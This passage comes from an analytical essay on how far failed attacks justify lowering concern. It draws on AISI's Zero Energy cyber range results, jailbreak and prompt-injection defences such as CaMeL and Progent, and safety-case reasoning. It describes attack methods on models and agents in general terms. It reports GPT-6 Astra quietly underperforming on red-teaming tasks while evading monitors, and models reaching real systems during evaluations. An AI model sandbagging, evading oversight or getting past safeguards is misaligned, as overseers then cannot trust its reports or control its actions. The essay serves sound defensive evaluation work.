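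Displacement benefits a company that wants to protect only itself. A small shop can reasonably hope that a thief who can't get past its email assistant will try another shop. But if every shop buys the same assistant with the same obstacle, the thief has no easier shop to try. Displacement also won't help an organisation whose documents the attacker particularly wants. A government or an insurer has to count the new victims' losses too, so an obstacle that only moves attacks around may not reduce the total harm.

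## Whether AI makes adaptation cheap and old results stale

Criminals can keep using one exploit for years partly because building a new one takes a lot of work. If AI makes new attacks much easier to build, an obstacle that stopped earlier attacks could fail even if the system it protects hasn't changed. How long a failed-attack result stays valid therefore depends on how quickly attackers improve.

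### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published strong evidence that such results can become outdated within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how three OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated network for testing attacks. It imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research.

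AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but left none in Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a British government agency, helped review the security architecture. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", which means its designers had considered how someone might attack it. A design review is weaker evidence of safety than a failed break-in, because reviewers who approve a plan can miss mistakes in its execution.

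Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this objective.

| Model | Result | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
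| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

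Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, since even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

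Suppose a company had tested a network like this one with GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI released it in July, and every attempt had failed. The result would have been accurate, but within four months it would have been a bad guide to what the best models could do, as AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November showed.

The Astra models succeeded by adapting. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A model tailored the attack to this network, although the researchers who broke image classifiers had insisted that people must tailor each attack by hand.

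OpenAI's risk ratings had also risen. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical". A model can qualify as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that standard.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI employs specialists to test these models, yet it overestimated how long its own network would last. Anyone who predicts that an obstacle will hold for another two years should probably be less confident than AISI was.

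### A head start and no defenders

The test conditions limit what the results show about real networks. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and restricted a more permissive version to approved security users. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards or find an equally capable model without safeguards.

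Protective software ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion. A model that spends 15 hours experimenting on a real company's network may well set off alarms.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking but hardly any better at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra's average success on tasks that involve finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the scores were 52% and 51%. If that pattern holds, the result of a failed attack may stay useful for longer when a security team noticed the attack than when the attacker couldn't find a way in.

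Having a security team doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack, though. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. The testers gained control of both organisations' central systems. One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other detected nothing.

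A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who was already inside. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

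This mistake probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since the older model presumably had the same advantage. The mistake also shows how a network can differ from the design experts approved. Real companies make such mistakes too, and an attacker looking for any route to a goal can use them.

Zorz lists several smaller limits. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 on. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. A small network offers fewer ways in but is quicker to search.

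The models also had no internet access or human help, which made the task harder. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve them.

These caveats are good reasons not to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a typical company for $168, but they weaken the comparison between the models much less. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that one model's failure can quickly become outdated, and weaker evidence about how often real attacks will succeed.

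### Other failures that didn't last

Before Zero Energy, another AISI range had also been solved sooner than earlier results suggested. In April 2026, AISI announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small company with weak defences. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

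The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because even one success shows that a model can do something. Anthropic had only updated an existing model, so a defender who waits for a new product name before retesting could miss such a change.

In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI then found that the same model could break into Zero Energy, a hardened network, every time. The results are compatible because the targets were different and Zero Energy had some protections switched off. But a reader who had seen only Irregular's result might have expected Zero Energy to withstand the model's attacks.

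The PHP flaws are an example from outside the laboratory. Nobody had been able to exploit them until a team used AI to help, although the flaws themselves hadn't become more serious in the meantime.

### Inventing an attack and running it

AI can make it easier to invent an attack or to run an existing one against more victims. The first change weakens obstacles that force attackers to redesign an attack once, and the second weakens obstacles that demand work on every victim, which are the ones Herley recommends. In the earlier break-even example, AI that cut the cost per target from $5 to $1 would turn the attacker's loss on every target into a profit.

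Real attacks provide evidence that running costs have fallen. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said this had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

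But according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that they too got in mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

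It is also unclear how much total harm has increased. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC later reported more AI-assisted attacks, but some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

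The best evidence that invention has become cheaper comes from the laboratory. In Zero Energy, the $168 covered both finding a route into an unfamiliar network and following it. That figure includes only the use of the model, not the cost of developing it or getting access to a version without safeguards. Even so, $168 would buy less than two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour.

An attack on the most heavily defended chatbots can be very hard to develop but cheap to run. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that beat classifiers which had survived thousands of hours of human effort. The attack took months of research to develop, but its queries cost only $330 against Anthropic's system and $210 against OpenAI's. Running it also triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary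 account.

So AI has made attacks easier for real criminals to run, but it has made new attacks easier to invent mainly in tests of the most capable models. The lack of new techniques in real attacks is only weak evidence that criminals couldn't invent them, because they can still exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames the expected rise in attacks on flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long".

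### How long a result might last

A simple calculation shows how a falling redesign cost could limit the life of an obstacle. Suppose getting round it costs F₀ today, and this cost halves every h months. Suppose also that an attacker could earn M from all the available targets before paying for the redesign. The obstacle stops making the attack unprofitable after t months, where

t = h × log₂(F₀ / M)

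In the earlier example, the redesign cost $50,000 and the attacker made $3 per target. The table shows how long the obstacle would last for products with different numbers of customers.

| Customers | Cost halves every 12 months | Cost halves every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 months | 22 months |
| 1,000 | 49 months | 12 months |
| 10,000 | 9 months | 2 months |

A small supplier could therefore be reassured by the same failed attack for years, but a large one for only a few months. Making the redesign ten times as expensive adds only the time its cost takes to halve about 3.3 times, which is 40 months if costs halve every year but only 10 if they halve every three months.

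These figures are invented, and nobody has measured h for a typical attack. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but two models tested on one network are far too little evidence to establish a trend. Costs also may not fall smoothly. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but GPT-6 Astra got in for a few hundred dollars, so a defender watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

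Criminals may also be using models some way behind the best ones, which would give defenders extra time. How much time depends on how soon comparable models become available without safeguards, so defenders who count on this delay are depending on other companies' release decisions and security.

Some obstacles remain even when AI makes attacks easier to redesign. If the company's email assistant can't send messages, no redesign will make it send one. But an AI attacker may find another way to get the invoices, as the Astra models were free to do on Zero Energy. The old result would still be correct about the email route, but it would no longer be much evidence of whether the invoices were safe.

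The NCSC responded to Zero Energy the day AISI published it. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", and the agency urged them to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the NCSC's practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

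That advice is reasonable even though Zero Energy differed from most real networks. Many risk assessments rank a threat low because it would take a skilled team several weeks, an estimate that may have been right at the time but may no longer be. A low ranking is less likely to be out of date if the reason for it is that the system holds nothing valuable.

### Defenders can automate too

Defenders can also use cheap attacks. Twelve runs against a test network would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, not counting the work of building the network. A company with access to such a model could repeat the test whenever a stronger model appeared, instead of relying on an old result.

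AI developers already use automated attacks to strengthen their models. OpenAI says it improved its safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated testing, then added new training techniques for Astra. In its own tests of jailbreaks meant to obtain help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths.

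It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the automated attacks, because OpenAI changed other things too. The figures also come from OpenAI's own tests. As with PIGuard, a good score against known attacks doesn't show how the model would perform against new ones.

A failed-attack result can also become outdated when the defender changes the system. A new version of a model might be vulnerable to an old jailbreak that the previous version resisted. OpenAI therefore retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A fixed attack suite suits this purpose because the goal is to catch known weaknesses that have returned, not to find new ones.

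In ordinary software, AI is helping defenders find flaws much faster. Horne said large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix can stop an attack that used to work, but it doesn't protect a computer until the owner installs it. A day after fixes for PHP came out, most owners of PHP servers had not installed them.

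Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's AI can break things while it experiments, but a company must make sure an automated fix doesn't shut down its own services. Better tools may therefore help attackers sooner, even if both sides can buy the same ones.

NIST (2026) also argues that developers should keep monitoring and updating AI systems rather than treat their security as settled. It bases this on a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Even without the proof, AISI's results give a practical reason to retest, because they show that a stronger attacker can succeed where an earlier one failed.

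An automated tester, like a human one, may not try. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model did worse than it could on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The same model broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. If a company asks such a model to attack its email assistant and the model reports failure, the assistant may be secure, or the model may have held back.

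## What evidence would justify lowering concern

How much a failed attack should lower concern depends on the test's detection power, which is the probability that it finds a weakness if there is one. An automated tester that holds back will probably miss a weakness, so its failure should hardly change anyone's mind. Concern should fall a lot when a team that nearly always finds weaknesses finds none.

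### How far to update

Suppose a defender thinks there is a probability π that a system has a weakness real attackers could exploit. A test with detection power d misses an existing weakness with probability 1 − d. If there is no weakness, the attack always fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a weakness after a failed test is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the threat is real should lower it to 47% (0.45/0.95) if the attack fails in a test with 10% detection power, or to 9% (0.05/0.55) if the test had 90% detection power. The table gives results for other starting points.

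| Belief before the test | After failure, d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

Two people can therefore read the same report of a failed attack and reasonably disagree, because they started with different estimates of how likely the defence was to be flawed. Adaptive attackers exposed problems in 42 of the 44 defences described earlier, so anyone judging a new defence of that kind should probably start by assuming at least a 90% chance that it is flawed. Even if the defence then survived a very good test, that chance would still be close to 50%.

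Repeating a test with the same team helps less than it seems to. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness, and that the team's chance of finding it, if it exists, is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. One failure lowers the probability of a weakness to 33%. A second failure by the same team lowers it only to 29%, because if there is a weakness, the first failure suggests that this team is bad at finding it. If the second failure came from an unrelated team of equally uncertain quality, the probability would fall to 20%.

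The formula works only if d and π refer to the same weakness and the same attackers. A test may be very good at finding weaknesses that an outsider could exploit in a day but useless for finding those that an insider would need a month to exploit.

### Estimating detection power

Nobody can measure detection power directly, because that would require knowing which weaknesses exist, but testers can check whether their attacks work where they should. The simplest check is to remove the obstacle and run the same attack again.

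*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a defense in which a language model writes rules about which tools an agent may use and ordinary code enforces them. On one set of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, no attack got past Progent, but no attack succeeded against the undefended agent either. In a typical run, the agent read the hidden instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. These tasks therefore provided almost no evidence of whether Progent worked.

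A system can also resist attacks by doing very little. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested a defence called DRIFT on 15 open models. No attack succeeded on four of the models, but these completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. An agent that can't do what its user wants usually can't do what an attacker wants either, so testers should report how much useful work the system did.

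Testers can also practise on systems with known weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on models that others have already broken, or on models built to be breakable. If testers find 18 of 20 planted weaknesses, their detection power is about 90%. But if they plant only five and find them all, their detection power could still be as low as 55%, and a failed test of that power would lower a 50% belief that a weakness exists only to 31%. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones.

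Another check is to relax the attacker's limits until success is certain. An attacker allowed to change a picture without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so an attack on an image classifier should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack program is faulty. Allowing larger changes should never lower the success rate. If a defence relies on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices, confirming that the attack works, and then gradually restoring the randomness.

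Finally, a company can give testers more access than it expects attackers to have. If those testers fail, outsiders with less access should fail too. If the testers get in, the company still has to work out whether an outsider could have done the same.

### Failed attacks on Progent

When a fixed set of attacks fails against a product, that result may not carry over even to the same product running on a different model. Progent's designers reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But when Xu and colleagues ran Progent on their 15 models, a standard attack that had not been adapted to it succeeded at least once on 14 of them. On Qwen3-32B, one of the two largest, the attack succeeded in 132 of 929 cases (14%). The main change was that smaller models were now writing Progent's rules.

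A failed adaptive attack with a stated budget is better evidence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack meant to persuade Progent's rule-writing model that the attacker's action was a routine part of the task. They tested it on a small open model, with eight user tasks in each of three simulated applications, and repeated the experiment three times. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent against the standard attack, and 2.6% with Progent against the adaptive attack.

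An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one may simply be a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording meant to influence the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They could have checked this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, but did not. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security products on this kind of defence. To their credit, they disclose that they tried only one type of adaptive attack and no automated optimisation, which means the experiment probably had little power to detect weaknesses in the defence.

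### A test that only output filtering survived

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker many more attempts. The study put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's hidden instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, using the chatbot's responses to improve its next attempts.

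Five defences eventually had a critical leak, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. A critical leak usually meant that all three secrets appeared in one response. These figures show roughly how detection improves with longer testing. A test that looked only for critical leaks would have found none in 25 rounds, three in 100 and all five in 300. Smaller leaks appeared within 25 rounds, so an alert tester would have had some warning.

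Output filtering was the only single defence that held. Ordinary code checked each response and blocked any that contained text from the hidden instructions. There were no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. By the rule of three, that would put the attack success rate below 0.02%.

But the program that scored the attacks also looked for exact text, so it could find almost nothing that the filter hadn't already blocked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks would have missed a secret that the chatbot reworded or encoded. The test had almost no chance of detecting such leaks, so someone who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of them should still think so after 15,000 failed attacks.

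The defences other than the output filter also worked better together than the headline result suggests. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except that filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have revealed a secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

### Knowing why an attack failed

The filter result is convincing for exact copies of the secrets because the code compares two pieces of text, and nothing an attacker writes to the chatbot can change how that comparison works. When a defender knows why an attack failed and the attacker can't change that reason, the result also applies to untried attacks.

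The defender has to be right about what the attacker can change. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied a defence against people who train a cheap model on a better model's answers. The defence alters the answers slightly so that the copy performs worse. Earlier tests had assumed that the copier would train on the answers exactly as received. A simple clean-up of the text before training made the copy much more accurate, without any extra queries.

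The company that runs the model controls other conditions. Some companies let users write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic removed that feature from its Claude models, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so an attack that needs it will fail on those models however skilled the attacker is. Defenders of those models have good reason to discount the attack for as long as the feature stays off. Libon and colleagues point out that companies offer different features and change them over time, so a result for one product may not apply to the next version.

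Publishing a model can let attackers change whatever made their attack fail. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein-design models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further.

### A guarantee for image classifiers

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that holds however hard anyone searches for an attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a method that works with any image classifier f. The method makes many copies of a picture x, adds different random noise to each, asks f to classify them all and returns the most common answer:

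g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The second part means that every pixel gets its own random change, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer g(x) can't change if the attacker alters the picture by less than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

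Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and the rest as "dog". Then R is 0.64. If the attacker alters the picture by 0.5, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by one standard deviation and still overlaps heavily with the old one. In the worst case, the boundary between "cat" and "dog" is perpendicular to the direction of movement. The share of copies classified as "cat" then falls to Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, which is still a majority. At an alteration of 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

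Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table shows how often the classifier was both correct and certified against changes of a given size, and how often it was correct without an attack.

| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

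A change of size 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. More noise allows a guarantee against larger changes but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds because f had to classify 100,000 noisy copies. The certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, since the method estimates p_A from a sample.

The guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations, such as a big sticker or a rotated picture. It also ensures only that the answer won't change, not that the answer is right. And an attacker may be able to make the two leading answers so close that the classifier returns neither. Gilmer and colleagues found few real attackers who had to keep their changes tiny, so a defender could have a valid proof about an attack that nobody would use.

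### A guarantee for AI agents

CaMeL, a 2025 design, offers a different kind of guarantee against prompt injection. It divides the work between two language models (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A planning model turns the user's request into a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but can't change the program.

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise today's messages and send the summary to a manager. The planning model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices. The instruction may cause the quarantined model to write a strange summary, but the program has no step that forwards invoices. CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from. If a recipient's address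 came from an email instead of the user, a security policy can stop the message or ask the user to approve it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its security policies switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

A defense's drawbacks depend heavily on the model. CaMeL's designers reported that a strong model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and that it used almost three times as many tokens with CaMeL. Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks on their 15 mostly small models, and *AttriGuard* (2026) timed two larger ones.

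| Source | Measure | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 94,000 |
| *AttriGuard* | Time per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 seconds | 165 seconds |
| *AttriGuard* | Time per task, Llama 3.3 70B | 14 seconds | 105 seconds |

Small models often can't write a program that runs, and one failed 68% of the time. Attackers still succeeded in only 20 of 13,935 attempts, 17 of them against a single model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Protecting 17 tasks cost between $5.40 and $18.37, depending on how many extra checks the researchers added.

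CaMeL's guarantee does not cover several kinds of harm. A hidden instruction can still produce a misleading summary, which may do damage if the manager acts on it. Narisetty and colleagues add that a user may paste in an attacker's text, which CaMeL then treats as trusted, or tire of approval requests and accept them all. CaMeL's designers also showed that it can leak information through side channels. For example, an attacker may learn something from whether the program stops with an error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that actions that are each allowed may do harm in combination.

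Sometimes the user's own instruction gives the attacker control. If an employee tells the assistant to pay an invoice using whatever details it lists, anyone who can alter the invoice can decide where the money goes. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems failed on much the same remaining cases, including this one, and concluded that this type of defence may be unable to prevent them.

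Xu and colleagues designed CapLite to rely less on the model. Fixed code derives the security rules from the tool descriptions. Before it reads any untrusted text, the agent must commit to every action that changes something, and each recipient, amount or destination must appear in the user's request or have the user's approval. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the argument from the design is stronger evidence than that count because it also covers attacks nobody has written. The tests mainly check that the code implements the design correctly. CapLite completed only 28.1% of tasks when nobody attacked, and it doesn't control what the agent writes in the body of a message.

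### What published guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues advise academic researchers, and AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises AI companies. Both recommend that defenders state a claim before testing it, including which attackers the defence should stop. AISI then asks developers to list their safeguards, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. It also wants outsiders to help gather or review the evidence.

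Carlini and colleagues put more weight on the testers' attitude. They say a defence's designers should try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work, then publish their code and model so that others can try too. They offer a long checklist but warn against following it blindly, because a useless defence could pass every item.

Neither document specifies how strong a safeguard has to be. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the research organisation GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. GovAI wants companies to report results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

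A safety case is one way to connect test results to a decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause serious harm from those based on safeguards.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help. To test its safeguards, the developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. The testers know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, may buy jailbreaks on black markets, and own no shares in the company. They keep their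 accounts when the system catches them, but the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account to the recorded time.

The developer then estimates how many attackers the delay would defeat. If a novice makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes E(r) days, then

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

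where p_before and p_after are the chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. In an invented example, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days, and the safeguards add 45. The attacker now needs 75 days to reach the same chance of success. If only a fifth of attackers who would persist for 30 days would persist for 75, the safeguards stop the other four-fifths from getting that far.

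This argument doesn't require the safeguards to hold forever. Testers keep looking for new attacks after the product is released, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk gets too close to the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, novices still needed time to use the jailbreak, so risk took three months to exceed the limit, and a one-month response was fast enough.

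Both periods are illustrative. Defenders need to notice and fix an attack in less time than the attacker needs to do serious harm. They couldn't do this for the email assistant, since an invoice is gone as soon as the assistant forwards it. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. They also assume that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, and they argued in 2025 that models couldn't reliably fake this. A developer would have to recheck that claim for every new model.

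AISI's summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, calls this one possible route from test results to decisions about releasing a model. The estimates used in this approach are very uncertain, as Clymer and colleagues admit, and many come from expert judgement.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

A simple calculation shows how much evidence each way of relaxing needs. Suppose relaxing saves S but has an expected loss of L if a weakness exists. Relaxing makes sense when the probability of a weakness is below S/L. The table applies this rule to four invented decisions by someone who initially puts that probability at 50%. The last column shows how many planted weaknesses the testers would have to find, without missing any, to demonstrate the necessary detection power with 95% confidence.

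| Decision | Saving | Expected loss if the weakness exists | Highest acceptable probability | Detection power needed | Planted weaknesses to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the threat lower until the next review | $10,000 | $25,000 | 40% | 33% | 3 |
| Cut spending on it | $20,000 | $200,000 | 10% | 89% | 26 |
| Remove a defence | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% | 98% | About 150 |
| Do something that could cause irreversible harm | $20,000 | $20 million | 0.1% | 99.9% | About 3,000 |

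A modest test is enough for the first decision because it is easy to reverse. Anyone who wants to remove a defence should run the test with that defence switched off, as Deep and colleagues did when they removed the output filter from their combined system.

No company is likely to plant 3,000 realistic weaknesses. For irreversible harm, a defender therefore needs either a reason for the attack's failure that attackers can't change or a guarantee that covers that harm. Publishing a model can cause such harm, because the developer can't recall the copies if someone later finds a way round its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave open models out of their safety case.

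These thresholds apply to the risk over a limited period. When deciding whether to lower concern, the defender should also set a date to repeat the test if better attackers are likely to appear within months.

### The cost of demanding too much

A defender who insists on a guarantee against every threat will have to accept other losses. On the models tested by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks by 3,450 in every 10,000. The undefended agents obeyed hidden instructions 16.7% of the time. If one task in 10,000 contained such an instruction, CaMeL would prevent about one hijacking for every 21,000 tasks lost. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the agent can empty a bank account, but not if it can only mislabel emails. If one task in 100 contained an attack, the loss would fall to about 210 tasks per hijacking prevented. Attackers who adapted their instructions would probably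 succeed more often, which would also make CaMeL more worthwhile.

Carlini and colleagues, who set a high standard for claims of robustness, also say that if attacks on an image classifier are very unlikely and its mistakes do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy from defending it may be too much. Clymer and colleagues warn that always assuming the worst in evaluations risks "crying wolf" and placing needless burdens on AI companies.

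No test or track record can meet a demand for proof that an attack will never succeed, as Herley argued. Excessive caution can also make a company less safe. If a protected assistant fails three tasks out of four, as CaMeL did on the small models, employees may start pasting their emails into an unprotected chatbot.
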